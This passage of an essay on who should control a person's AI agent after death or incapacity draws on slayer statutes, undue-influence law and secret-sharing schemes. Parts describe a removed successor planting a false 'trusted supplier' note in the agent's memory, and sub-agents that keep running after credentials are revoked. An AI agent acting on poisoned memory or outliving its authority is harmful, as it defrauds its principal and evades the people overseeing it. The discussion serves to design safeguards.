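Washington's chapter 11.84 disqualifies anyone who wilfully and unlawfully exploits a vulnerable adult financially. Without a conviction, the court needs clear, cogent and convincing evidence, a higher standard than section 2-803 sets for murder. The abuser may still inherit if the victim knew about the exploitation and later confirmed the gift.

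California's Probate Code section 259 also covers physical abuse and neglect of an elderly or dependent adult, but it is harder to satisfy. The court must find clear and convincing evidence that the person committed the abuse, acted in bad faith, and was reckless, oppressive, fraudulent or malicious. It must also find that from the time of the abuse until death, the victim was substantially unable to manage money or resist fraud and undue influence. The abuser then loses any share in what the lawsuit recovers for the estate, which may be much less than the whole inheritance, and cannot serve as a fiduciary under a document the victim signed during that period. In Illinois, by contrast, a person found guilty of exploiting, abusing or neglecting someone cannot inherit from them, according to the encyclopedia entry hosted by PrivacyTools.

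Washington's approach suits agents best. If the importer's daughter used the agent to send herself her mother's savings, the logs would show the payments, and she should lose her place as successor even if her mother later died naturally. The higher standard of proof is sensible because abuse is easier to allege than murder. *Inheritance Crimes* (Horton and Weisbord, 2021) argues that the usual grounds for attacking a will, incapacity and undue influence, are vague and let judges and juries substitute their own preferences for the donor's. A broad ban on "abusive" successors would have the same fault, so a ban on listed acts, such as unauthorised payments to oneself, would be easier to apply fairly.

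Authority over an agent can also pass when the principal becomes incapacitated. A successor who drugs her or leaves her in a coma has not killed anyone, so a slayer statute would not stop him from taking over. Under Oklahoma's 1915 statute, which Blackwell reprints, anyone who caused another person's disability could not collect insurance payable on it, and the money went to the disabled person. A transfer rule needs an equivalent provision that prevents whoever causes the incapacity from taking control because of it.

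### Killing the person ahead in line

Suppose the importer's brother, who is second in line to control her agent, kills her daughter, who is first. He doesn't gain control right away because the importer is still alive, but he is now first in line. When the importer dies of old age ten years later, should he take control?

The *Restatement (Third) of Restitution*, a summary of American law on unjust gains, does not allow a killer to improve his position by killing someone with a better claim. Bennardo (2016) disagrees in *Slaying Contingent Beneficiaries*, arguing that someone who hopes to inherit from a living person owns nothing, because that person can change her mind. On this view, the killer still owns nothing after the killing, and what he eventually receives comes from her decision not to change her will.

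Bennardo would limit what a killer can gain by killing another heir. For example, a father might have $300,000 and no will, so that his wife would inherit $225,000 and his son from an earlier relationship $75,000. If the son kills his stepmother and the father later dies, Bennardo would give the son $75,000, as if she were still alive. But if the father had made a will and left it unchanged for a year after the killing, Bennardo would follow the will, even if the son took everything and the father never learned that his wife was murdered.

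The Restatement's rule is better for an agent. A place in the line of succession may have no value in property law, but moving from second to first greatly raises the gain a killer can expect. Bennardo's reliance on the owner's silence is also weak when the principal does not know what happened, has lost capacity, or is afraid of the killer. Even Bennardo's limited version of the rule would exclude the importer's brother in the first year, because command of the agent cannot be divided as $300,000 can, and the brother would have had none of it if the daughter were alive.

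### What a killer would have to give up

A court that takes a house from an heir can change the name on the deed and order him to leave. Removing someone from control of an AI agent takes more work, and slayer statutes do not describe how to do it.

The provider would first cancel the killer's credentials and stop the agent from treating his messages as orders. It would also have to suspend any standing instructions he had given, because an agent told to send a payment every month will keep sending it after he loses his login.

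Copies of an agent are harder to take away, because its saved instructions and memory files are ordinary data. A killer who has downloaded them can load them into a new account and create a second agent that has the importer's supplier and price information and can imitate her letters. A court can order him to delete the files but cannot be sure that he has. The next successor should therefore change every password and account number that the files contain.

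A successor who has been removed can still affect the original agent through its memory. If the daughter directs the agent for a month after killing her mother, she can leave a note that a certain company is a trusted supplier whose invoices need no checking, and the agent may still rely on that note long after she loses authority. The provider should keep a copy of the memory from before the death and a record of later changes, so that her replacement can remove what she added.

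Finally, the agent may have started other agents, such as one that negotiates freight rates with its own login and budget. Cancelling the daughter's password would not necessarily stop that agent, so the provider needs a record of every agent and digital pass that derives from the original authority, and a way to cancel them together. This is feasible within one company's systems, but doing it across several companies would require the shared standards for delegation that Flanagan and colleagues found missing.

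A killer should keep the property that was already his. Section 2-803 leaves him half of jointly owned property. Some state laws take that half too, and Bennardo reports criticism that they may be unconstitutional. Similarly, if a couple shared a household agent, the provider could give the killer his own calendar and messages but withhold the victim's.

### When a child or an ally takes over

A killer who is disqualified may still have influence through relatives. Under section 2-803, a forfeited gift can pass to the killer's own descendants, a point the drafters clarified in 1993. Maryland instead bars anyone from inheriting from a victim through the murderer, according to PrivacyTools. Bennardo notes that the usual slayer rule also does not stop a close relative from inheriting the victim's property and later leaving it to the killer.

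The English solution is fairer to children, who have done nothing wrong. It works for property because a trustee can hold money until a child grows up, but an agent needs orders immediately. If the importer's daughter killed her and the daughter's ten-year-old son was next in line, an adult would have to give orders for him, perhaps his mother's husband or closest friend. It is better to let the boy inherit the shares and their income while an independent fiduciary directs the agent.

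Adult allies are harder to exclude. Section 2-803 covers accomplices, but a killer's husband who knew nothing about the murder may still do whatever she asks from prison. Disqualifying everyone who loves her would be unjust, and nobody could apply such a test reliably. The transfer rule could instead appoint him on the condition that he takes no instructions from her and sends her none of the principal's money, and remove him if he breaks it. The agent's logs would show a payment to her lawyer, but not that an order he typed came from her over the phone.

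### Money that nobody can get back

A current California case shows how much can depend on timing. Prosecutors have charged Nick Reiner with murdering his parents, the film director Rob Reiner and the photographer Michele Reiner, in December 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. He wants to pay for his defence with more than $500,000 from a trust his parents set up for him, according to ABC13 Houston's *Nick Reiner fights for access to trust fund for defense* (2026).

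His lawyers argue that half of the trust was already his. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the trust was to pay him half at 30 and the rest at 35. He turned 30 in September 2023, more than two years before the killings, and his lawyers' filing says he never received the money. The trustee relies on California's slayer statute. In a filing quoted in Q107's *Nick Reiner blocked from accessing trust fund ahead of murder trial*, she argues that if a court convicts him, the law will treat him as having died before his parents, and his brother and sister will take the trust.

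The court has to deal with a killing that has not been proved against Reiner and money that may have been due to him before it happened. The trustee accepts that Reiner is innocent until proven guilty and would receive the money if acquitted. But she says nobody could get the money back if she paid him now and a jury later convicted him. On 23 October 2026 the lawyers told the judge they were seeking a settlement, with mediation planned for December, according to *Reiner Family Attorneys to Hold December Mediation over Trust Fund Dispute* (2026). Five days later the judge was still deciding how Reiner could take part from custody, according to *Judge Clarifies Nick Reiner's Participation Mode in Upcoming Mediation* (2026).

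Command of an agent is simpler in one respect, because nobody could say that the importer's daughter had earned it at 30, and any power she had to act for her mother would ordinarily have ended when her mother died. But the trustee's practical worry is much greater for an agent. The Reiner trust can sit in an account until the verdict, while a successor uses an agent every day. If the importer's agent makes 40 payments a week (an invented figure), it will make more than 6,000 in the three years that a trial and appeals might take.

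Section 2-803 would recover only some of that money. Someone who received a gift must return it or pay its value, but a good-faith buyer keeps the property, and a supplier keeps payment for a genuine debt. A company that handed something over in good faith before it had written notice of the claim owes nothing. The killer is personally liable but may have already spent the money on lawyers. A refund also can't retrieve a trade secret that the agent emailed to a competitor, or restore records that it deleted. Because forfeiture mostly prevents harm an agent could do after the verdict, the rules also have to limit what a new successor may do early on.

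Bennardo does not expect the slayer rule to prevent many killings either, and regards deterrence as a side benefit at most.

### Letting the principal waive the rule

Vars proposes letting people opt out of the slayer rule in their wills. Bennardo writes that only Wisconsin explicitly allows this, and that its courts may also set the rule aside when that would better carry out the dead person's wishes.

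There is a good case for the proposal. A man with a terminal illness may want his wife to help him die and then to inherit, and a mother may want to provide for a son whose illness makes him dangerous. If the slayer rule exists to carry out the victim's probable wishes, a clear statement of those wishes should override it. Most states reject the proposal because the rule is also meant to stop killers from profiting.

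A waiver is more dangerous when it covers an agent. Someone who can frighten a principal into naming him as successor can also frighten her into signing a waiver, which would let him keep control even if he were convicted. The waiver would therefore help most when the designation was least trustworthy. With the invented figures used earlier for the gain from harm, a valid waiver would raise a killer's expected gain from 5.6 to 8, because he would keep the full gain even if caught.

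A general waiver should therefore not apply to command of the agent. The principal could still waive forfeiture of property where the law permits it, which would meet most of the needs behind Vars's proposal. Assisted dying might justify a narrow exception for a principal who confirms her wishes privately to an independent doctor and lawyer. Even then, someone else could direct the agent while the surviving spouse kept the money, and few couples would be much worse off.

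### When the next in line makes the accusation

Every rule that disqualifies a killer also rewards a person who can make an innocent successor look guilty. The importer's brother, for example, takes control if he persuades a court that his innocent niece probably poisoned her mother, which is all the civil standard of proof requires.

He may not have to go that far, because one registered letter could stop the agent for months. Under section 2-803, a company that receives written notice of a claimed forfeiture becomes liable for anything it then hands to a successor who turns out to be the killer. A bank can protect itself by depositing the money with the court, where the delay does little harm. A provider would probably lock the daughter out.

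Utah's slayer statute, as amended in 2026, offers a more careful model for emergencies. The Utah Code's *Definitions -- Effect of homicide on intestate succession* (2026) lets a court freeze a suspected killer's assets before deciding guilt. The court can do this without warning the suspect only if the property will probably be needed to pay what the killer owes and would probably disappear if the suspect were warned. Where there is no conviction, the court can also decline to disinherit someone if doing so would create a "manifest injustice".

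However, only the dead person's estate can request a freeze, and the importer's brother manages her estate. He would be the accuser, the executor and the next successor. A transfer rule should not let the person who gains from a disqualification control the evidence for it. The court could appoint someone independent to bring the claim, and neither the brother nor the niece should direct the agent while the claim is pending.

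The rule also needs to deter people from making accusations they know are false. It could take away their own place in the line of succession, and require sworn facts before a provider suspends anyone for more than a few days. It should not punish accusers who are merely wrong. The next in line is often the relative who knew the household best and first noticed something odd about the death, and he may keep quiet if reporting it puts his own place at risk.

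## Choosing who receives authority and how much

Slayer rules take effect only after a killing, but the choice of successor can weaken the motive beforehand by limiting how much any one person stands to gain. The table below reuses the invented figures from the earlier calculation, in which a sole heir who kills the principal can expect to gain 5.6.

| Who takes over | Expected gain to one person acting alone | Who still has a motive |
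|---|---|---|
| One person, named openly | 5.6 | That person |
| One person, named in secret | 5.6 × the chance they give themselves of being named | Anyone who guesses well |
| One of five people, drawn by lot | 1.12 | All five, a little each |
| Any two of three holders | 0 | Two holders who plot together |
| An independent trustee | About the value of its fee | The trustee, if the fee is large |
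| Nobody (shutdown) | 0 for would-be successors | Rivals who want the agent gone, at about 8 |

These figures cover only control of the agent. The furniture importer's daughter may still inherit her mother's shares, and no rule about the agent can remove that motive for harm.

### One person, named openly or in secret

Most principals will probably want to name one person they trust. That person can learn the work in advance and take over quickly, but also knows exactly what they would gain from the principal's death. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this danger through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, for agents that run on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). When an owner dies, the agent passes to a named heir. If the heir does not claim it, registered humans vote on a new owner, and if the vote fails, the agent goes to a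 commons. The paper then criticizes its own standard, concluding that automatic transfer on death can look like "an assassination market with a settlement layer".

Secrecy lowers the gain a successor can expect. If the daughter thinks she has an even chance of being named, her expected gain falls from 5.6 to 2.8. But an only child who has worked in the company for ten years can guess that she has been named, and if she is 90 per cent sure, her expected gain is still above 5. The better argument for secrecy is that the importer can change her choice of successor without provoking anyone. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather because he feared that a new will would disinherit him, and he would not have had that fear if he had not known he was an heir.

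Secrecy also invites forged claims. After the principal dies, three relatives might each produce a letter naming them as successor, and nobody alive could say which was genuine. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (Prost, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this for cryptocurrency. The owner orders three to five copies of a glass disc with a random microscopic surface and gives all but one to custodians such as banks. A notary holds a sealed envelope for each heir, containing a number that identifies spots on the disc. Measuring those spots yields a secret code. While alive, the owner publishes a hash of each code, which anyone can use to check the code but nobody can use to work it out. The public record names no heir, and a forged letter fails without a code that matches a published hash.

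Nobody has built the disc, and Prost concedes that a notary who opened an envelope and obtained a copy could claim an heir's share once the network had accepted the death. Secrecy would also leave an agent's successor unprepared. An heir can receive cryptocurrency without training, but a secret successor would learn on the same morning that the importer had died and that forty suppliers were waiting for instructions.

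### Drawing lots

Suppose the importer lists five people and a random draw after her death picks one. Each then expects a fifth of the prize, so the gain from killing her falls to 0.8 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.12. That is well below the cost of 4 assumed earlier for murder but slightly above the cost of 1 assumed for a false report of incapacity.

Drawing the successor at random from five candidates still leaves the total prize the same size. Each candidate has a smaller motive than a single named heir would, but a list of five is more likely to include somebody reckless. Any candidate could also improve their odds from one in five to one in four by killing another. The draw has to be unpredictable until it happens, because anyone who could compute or rig the result beforehand would be in the same position as a named heir.

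Drawing lots can also pick someone unfit. A large company might find five people able to run its purchasing, but the importer might know only two. Adding cousins to the list would lower each person's expected gain but raise the chance of a bad successor. The draw also can't stop a winner who doesn't want the role from selling it to the candidate who wanted it most. Lots suit a group of similarly qualified people, such as the partners in a law firm, better than a family.

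### How to split a key

Threshold control requires a set number of holders to agree before anyone can use authority. With ordinary locks, this quickly becomes impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir's method uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve whose equation has k − 1 as its highest power. To split a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it, the owner picks a random curve of that kind that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. The owner then gives each person a different point on the curve, excluding the one on the axis.

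When any two of three people should be able to recover the secret, the curve is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the owner randomly picks a slope of 3, the line is 5 + 3x. The daughter receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 8. The brother receives the height at x = 2, which is 11, and the company's accountant receives the height at x = 3, which is 14. Together, the daughter and the brother can see that the line rises by 3 with each step, so its height at x = 0 must be 5, which is the secret. Any other pair can recover it the same way.

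The daughter can't learn anything about the secret from her share alone, because a line through her point could cross the axis anywhere, and exactly one slope produces each crossing. To make every possible secret equally likely, Shamir uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 at a prime. 17 would do here, but real systems use enormous primes. A faster computer wouldn't help an attacker who had her share, because the missing information isn't in it.

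A two-of-three split survives one lost share and one stolen share at the same time. Requiring all three shares is much more fragile. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, held an election whose software needed keys from all three trustees to decrypt the votes, so that no two could collude. One trustee lost his key, and the result could never be read. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to hold the election again with a two-of-three threshold. This accepts the risk that two trustees could collude, which the original design had tried to exclude.

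### What two of three does to the motive

If the daughter kills the importer under this arrangement, she still cannot give the agent an order unless her uncle or the accountant agrees. As long as they both refuse improper orders, she gains nothing from command of the agent.

Two holders who plot together can gain the whole prize. Suppose the daughter and her uncle split the prize of 10 equally, and assume the chance that someone proves the crime rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because each depends on the other's silence. Their joint gain is 0.8 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = 4.8, or 2.4 each. At a cost of 4 to each killer, murder would have left a sole heir better off but leaves both of them worse off. A false report of incapacity, at a cost of 1 to each, still leaves both better off. The daughter must also find out whether her uncle is willing, and asking him is dangerous if he is not. Threshold control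 works best when the holders have little in common, which favors choosing an accountant or a lawyer over a third relative.

When one holder dies, another can gain power. While three people hold shares, the uncle and the accountant can ignore the daughter. If the accountant dies and nobody replaces him, every order needs both survivors, so she gains a veto and can hold up the payroll until her uncle gives her what she wants. She could give orders without his consent if the rule let either survivor act alone to avoid deadlock, or if her husband took the accountant's place. The importer should therefore name reserves in advance, and the survivors should have no say in the choice.

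A share is only a number, so the daughter could also take the accountant's share from the safe and recover the key without anyone's help. Shamir points out that the owner can issue new shares by drawing a new line through the same secret, and that old shares do not combine with new ones. But two old shares still recover the key, so if the daughter already has both, somebody has to change the key itself.

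The mathematics also doesn't prevent any two holders from rebuilding the key while the importer is away for the weekend. The provider (or some other lock) has to refuse the key until it has accepted that the importer has died or been found incapacitated. In Prost's design, one group holds shares of a secret, custodians hold the discs, and an heir's code confers no rights until the network has recorded the death. For large estates, Prost would require several custodians with no interest in the estate to confirm the death.

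If an agent needs orders every day, rebuilding its key each time is also risky, because the person whose laptop assembles the key can keep a copy. Shamir described a solution for a company that signs its cheques electronically. Executives carry cards, and a signing machine accepts any three of them, makes a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque, and destroys the copy. An agent's provider could similarly require two approvals for each order and never give anyone the key.

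The importer can also give some people more authority than others. In Shamir's example, the president's card counts as three approvals, a vice-president's as two and an executive's as one. The number of approvals needed can also vary with the order. She might let any one holder pause the agent for a day, require two for payments above a certain sum, and require all three to sell the company's stock. If an order needs k approvals from n holders, any n − k + 1 holders can block it by refusing. For example, if the payroll needed all three, one angry relative could leave the staff unpaid.

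### Recovery by guardians

Some cryptocurrency wallets already let a group of chosen people transfer control. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) compared 77 published recovery systems and checked its categories against commercial products. In the Argent wallet, the owner picks guardians in advance. If she loses access, a majority of them can approve a recovery, which takes effect after 48 hours. The guardians approve a new key instead of rebuilding the old one, so they have no secret to steal afterwards. Safe's RecoveryHub lets a chosen person propose new owners for an account, and the current owners can cancel the proposal during a delay.

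These products were designed for a living owner who has lost her phone. She can request the recovery herself, and she can object if a guardian starts one without her consent. A dead or unconscious owner can do neither, so a delay protects her successor only if somebody else has the right to object. According to Becerra Sanchez and colleagues, only a small part of the literature deals with inheritance.

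They also conclude that recovery shifts trust without eliminating it. Guardians can collude, sell their votes or give in to threats, and a guardian list published on a blockchain shows attackers whom to approach. Collusion came up in 22 of the 77 systems and coercion in only eight, but they consider eight an undercount because researchers rarely model coercion.

Coordination is also slow. In one field study, 18 people each gave five physical shares to friends and relatives, 90 recipients in total, and later had to collect any three of the five. The method proved practical, but gathering the shares could take days or weeks. Most families could wait that long for savings, but an agent that has to run payroll on Friday would need someone with limited powers in the meantime.

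### Separating command from benefit

Trust law offers another way to divide a successor's gain. A trustee controls property but must use it for the beneficiaries, who receive the income but cannot give the trustee orders. If a trust company directed the importer's agent and the daughter received the profits, the daughter would gain no new power over payments by killing her mother, and the trust company could not lawfully keep the money it moved.

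American law allows authority to be divided more finely. O'Brien explains in *Law Firms as Trust Directors* that in a directed trust, someone who is neither the trustee nor the settlor (the person who created the trust) guides the trustee on part of the trust's management. A model statute for these arrangements appeared in 2017. The importer could give a trust company daily control of the agent, let a lawyer decide about selling the business, and leave the income to her family.

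But dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for a decision. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* reports that 47 states authorise directed trusts, and that in many places the director need not be a fiduciary and the law excuses a trustee who follows the director's instructions. A lawyer who owes the family no duty could then order the agent to make a ruinous sale, and the trust company could carry out the order without blame. The trust document should impose a fiduciary duty on whoever makes the decision.

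Institutions also have their own interests. A trust company that earns a fee for as long as the agent runs has a reason to keep it running even when the family would be better off closing it. If the fee begins only when the importer dies, the company gains from her death, though no individual employee gains much. Prost recognises the same risk in paying witnesses to report a death, and says their fees must stay too small to tempt anyone to cause one.

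The importer could go further and pay her future successor only while the importer is alive and well, which would give the successor something like an insurable interest in the importer's life. Suppose the daughter receives 0.5 a year for standing ready and expects her mother to live another twenty years. If, as before, each year of waiting makes money worth 5 per cent less to her, those payments are worth about 6.1 today, and she loses them if she kills her mother. Her expected gain from the killing then drops from 5.6 to 0.8 × (7 − 6.1), or about 0.7.

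The effect weakens as the importer ages. With three years left, the remaining payments are worth only about 1.4, and the expected gain rises back to about 4.5. The arrangement also rewards the daughter for hiding her mother's death, denying that her mother has lost capacity, or pressing for treatment her mother would have refused. Someone who does not receive the payments should therefore report the importer's condition.

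### Shutting the agent down

If the agent stops when its principal dies, nobody can gain control of it by killing the principal. Stopping is probably the best default for a personal assistant that answers mail and books restaurants, because the family can read its records without needing it to act. A provider can easily stop an agent, but Hu and Fangting argue that heirs may have no way to shut down one that runs on a blockchain built so that nobody can stop a program.

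For the furniture company, shutdown would destroy much of the agent's value. Staff and suppliers would go unpaid, and the unwritten knowledge in the agent's memory, such as which factory always ships late, would be unavailable until someone reconstructed it. Shutdown would make the principal safer from her family but less safe from her competitors, because it would reward the rival from the earlier calculation, whose expected gain of about 8 is larger than the sole heir's 5.6.

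### An agent that inherits itself a job

A more radical option keeps the agent working but gives nobody command of it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) is a speculative design for such a scheme, written in the format of a technical standard. A living person writes an "agentic will" with the help of an AI interviewer, covering what the agent may say, what it may spend, what it must never do and what may end it. The person can revise the will at any time and test it by watching a simulated agent deal with a grieving relative or an impostor. The public prototype supports these steps but does not activate wills.

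In the full design, the will becomes unchangeable once the system accepts that its author has died. Her money goes to the agent instead of an heir. The agent runs inside a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's operator cannot alter, and it pays for its own computing. It can spend only the income its funds earn, so nobody can persuade it to empty the account. It may move to newer AI models, but the original will binds each of them. Ending the agent requires a procedure that the author agreed to beforehand, such as a court's confirmation, a community vote or a joint decision by her descendants.

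This means no human gains command of the agent by inheriting it, but a charity, a supplier or a nephew whom the agent will pay still benefits from the death. Hu and Long describe the incentive to murder as "reduced not removed". Fixing the will at death may even strengthen the nephew's motive. If the current version favours him, he has a reason to kill his aunt before she revises it, and no trustee will be able to reconsider his share afterwards.

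The drawback is that nobody can correct the agent. Hu and Long recall that Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. People can read *The Trial* because Brod refused, whereas a faithful agent would have burned it. Human trustees and courts have long adapted dead people's instructions to events they did not foresee. If the importer's will told her agent to keep buying from a family-run factory in Vietnam, the agent might go on buying after a fraudster had acquired the factory. Her descendants could perhaps vote to end the agent, but they could not tell it to change supplier. And if ending it takes, say, two votes out of three, the problems of threshold control return, and anyone who would receive the leftover money has a motive to exploit them.

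### A trustee trained on the principal

*Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) summarises a less rigid approach that Murphy developed with David Hirsch, a fellow lawyer at the American firm McGuireWoods. They propose training an AI model on the settlor's emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, so that it could predict what she would have decided.

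Murphy's examples show why a model of a dead person could be useful. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy in one California county. It grew enormously after her death, and a court had to decide whether she would have wanted to help people elsewhere. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for reasons higher than profit, but did not foresee how much money it would lose. A model of either person could at least have offered an answer, although nobody could have checked it against what the real person would have said.

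In most states the model could not be the trustee, because software is not a legal person and nobody can sue it. Murphy suggests making a limited liability company the trustee, with a human manager whose contract requires him to follow the model's directions. He presents the manager as a safeguard against the model's mistakes, but a manager who must obey cannot correct them. If the manager may refuse, he has some of the power that the arrangement was meant to keep out of human hands. Requiring him to obey would also have been hard to reconcile with older trust law. According to a 1957 summary quoted in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, trustees had to do for themselves whatever they could reasonably be expected to do.

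One of the more cautious options the two lawyers describe is to use the model as an adviser. According to McGuireWoods, they conclude that a properly structured version could probably make decisions under human oversight, but that whether anyone should set one up is a separate question. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* gives one reason for doubt, which is that each generation has had to stop making decisions before the next could learn to make them.

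The model would advise the three holders of the importer's agent, but it would have no vote and inherit nothing. If it predicted that the importer would probably have stayed loyal to the factory in Vietnam, two of the holders could still cancel the order after learning who now owned the factory. Someone should keep a fixed copy of the training material, because otherwise a relative could add a few warm emails about himself and change the model's predictions of her judgment when she could no longer object.

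## Designations obtained by pressure or manipulation

Persuading a principal to hand over her agent is usually easier than killing her to get it. Suppose the furniture importer has named her brother as successor. She breaks a hip, and her daughter moves in to cook, drive and look after the phone. Every evening the daughter complains that the brother never visits and says she can't go on caring for someone who doesn't trust her. After two months the importer gives in and names her daughter instead. The importer's mind is clear, and nobody has forged anything or threatened to hurt her.

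### Pressure without a threat

Lawyers call this undue influence. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a report from the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes it as pressure that overpowers someone's mind without convincing them that they want the result. Persuasion is lawful, so if the daughter had convinced her mother that she would run the company better than her uncle, the designation would stand, however selfish the daughter's reasons.

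Undue influence can happen to someone with full mental capacity. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The importer can do all four. Fraud works through a false belief, for example if the daughter had shown her mother a forged bank statement suggesting that the brother was stealing. California's Civil Code defines duress as unlawfully confining people or withholding their property, and puts threats of violence under the related heading of menace.

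The distinctions affect what a provider should check. A doctor's letter would confirm that the importer understood what she was doing on the day she changed her successor, but it would not show what happened in the two months before. Confirming the change with her through a separate channel would detect a change her daughter had made alone, but in this case the importer would confirm it.

### How a court infers what it cannot see

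Pressure on a person making a will happens in private, and that person is usually dead by the time anyone sues. In England the challenger has to prove the pressure. According to the Law Commission, a court with only circumstantial evidence is likely to conclude that the favoured person used legitimate persuasion. Challengers have therefore tended to argue that the dead person did not know and approve the will's contents, even when their real complaint was pressure.

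American courts ease the challenger's task with a presumption. Its standard statement is section 8.3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Property*, a legal summary published by the American Law Institute (ALI). The challenger must first show that the favoured person had a confidential relationship with the donor. ALI's case note *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024) lists three kinds: fiduciary, reliant and dominant-subservient. Respective examples would be a lawyer, a trusted financial adviser and a carer who controls a frail patient.

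The challenger then shows that the document was made in suspicious circumstances. The National Law Review's examples include a donor who was isolated and dependent on the beneficiary, a beneficiary who helped to prepare the will, and doubts about the donor's capacity. Together, the relationship and the circumstances raise a presumption of undue influence, which the favoured person has to rebut.

Legal systems differ on how strong the favoured person's answer must be. Under the Restatement, as quoted in Mondaq's *Issues in Trust Estate Litigation*, the favoured person only has to produce some evidence, and the challenger must still persuade the court. Most states go further and require the favoured person to persuade the court, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*.

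| Rule | What the challenger shows first | What the favoured person must then do |
|---|---|---|
| English law now | Undue influence itself | Answer the challenger's proof |
| Restatement | Confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances | Produce some evidence against it |
| Most American states | The same | Persuade the court that there was no undue influence |
| Law Commission's proposal | Reasonable grounds to suspect it | Persuade the court, on the balance of probabilities |
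| California's rule for carers | That the person was a carer of a dependent adult | Prove it by clear and convincing evidence |

If the evidence is evenly balanced at the end, the daughter keeps her place under the first two rules and loses it under the other three.

*Gestner v. Divine* (2022), which involved an Idaho family much like the importer's, shows how hard the first step can be. A widow changed a family trust to cut out her stepchildren and leave everything to her own daughter, who lived with her, cared for her and was next in line as trustee. The Idaho Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's presumption but held that it did not arise. The court found no fiduciary relationship, because the widow was not a beneficiary of the trust when she changed it, and it found that the daughter did not dominate her. When the widow's own lawyer raised the possibility of undue influence, she assured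 him that her daughter did not tell her what to do. That may well have been true, but a frightened or exhausted mother might tell her lawyer the same thing.

### California's rules for drafters and carers

In 1993 the press reported that a California lawyer was writing estate plans for his elderly clients that left large gifts to himself and his colleagues. The legislature responded with a presumption against anyone who drafts a document in their own favour, and in 1997 it extended the rule to carers. The current version, California's *Probate Code section 21380*, presumes fraud or undue influence in a gift to any of these people:

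- the person who drafted the document;
- a fiduciary who transcribed it or had someone transcribe it;
- a "care custodian" of a dependent adult, if the adult signed the document while receiving care or within 90 days before or after;
- a carer who began to marry or live with the dependent adult during that care or within 90 days after it, if the gift came less than six months later.

The presumption also covers close relatives, cohabitants and employees of people in the first three groups. Drafters cannot rebut it, and anyone else who tries and fails must pay all costs of the case, including lawyers' fees.

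A donor can make such a gift safely by having an independent attorney review it under *Probate Code section 21384*. The attorney meets the donor without any heir or beneficiary present, explains what the gift would do (including to people named in earlier documents), and tries to find out whether anyone pressured or manipulated the donor into making it. If satisfied, the attorney signs a certificate of independent review, and the presumption no longer applies. *Probate Code section 21370* requires that the attorney have no personal, professional or financial relationship with the beneficiary and gain nothing from the document, not even an appointment as fiduciary.

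The statute does not state when the attorney must sign the certificate. Phipps (2023), in *Better Late Than Never but Never Late Is Better*, notes that attorneys often finish it a few days after the donor has signed the gift, which puts the gift at risk. The timing matters more for an AI agent, because a successor might already be giving it instructions before the certificate is finished.

However, the carer rule does not cover the importer's daughter. *Probate Code section 21382* exempts gifts to relatives within the fourth degree, including children, siblings and first cousins. The California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008), which shaped the current law, defended the family exemption because people naturally leave money to relatives. The same report cited a 1998 national study in which relatives had committed over 85 per cent of confirmed financial abuse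 of older people, and home care providers 1.7 per cent.

That defence is weaker for agents, because most mothers want their children to inherit but fewer would want a particular child to control the company's payments. The California rule probably would not cover a designation alone, since it concerns gifts of property and the right to direct an agent is not clearly property. A transfer rule can use the same presumption without the exemption, but it would then apply to every daughter who cares for her mother, including many honest ones.

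### Marrying into control

On 16 May 2025, the Law Commission recommended letting courts infer undue influence over a will when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The judge would have to consider any relationship of influence, what the suspected person did while the will was being made, and the surrounding circumstances. The person best placed to explain what happened would then have to do so.

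It also recommends abolishing the little-known rule in England and Wales that marriage automatically revokes an existing will. Unless the person makes another will, the new spouse inherits most or all of the estate. This rewards "predatory marriage", in which someone marries a vulnerable person for their money. Marrying requires less mental capacity than making a will, so a person can revoke their will by marrying and be unable to make a new one. The marriage revokes the will even if the person lacked the capacity to marry.

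The argument for the present rule, as the Law Society notes, is that without it a spouse might get nothing under an old will. The Law Commission replies that a surviving spouse can already ask a court for reasonable provision from the estate.

None of this is law yet. The government welcomed the report in May 2025, and a full response was due within a year. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) still listed it as awaiting a decision. On 30 June the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons that the marriage recommendation was "well evidenced" but did not commit to adopting it, according to Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026). A House of Lords committee complained in October about the lack of action. In her reply, Sackman promised a formal response "as soon as possible", according to Rose's *Minister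 drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (2026).

California had a similar gap. In *Estate of Richard Pryor* (FindLaw), the comedian's daughter argued that her stepmother, who had been his carer, should not benefit from the exemption for spouses because she had obtained the marriage itself by fraud and undue influence. The six-month limit on gifts to carers who marry now covers the most suspicious cases. *Ultramodern Undue Influence* (Simmons, 2023) reviews research that found secret weddings and one held less than a week before the owner died.

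A provider could accidentally recreate the English problem if its software made a new spouse the default successor. When the importer married, her spouse would replace her brother as successor even if she never opened the settings page. Marriage should not change who controls an agent unless the principal makes a new designation.

### A change that takes seconds

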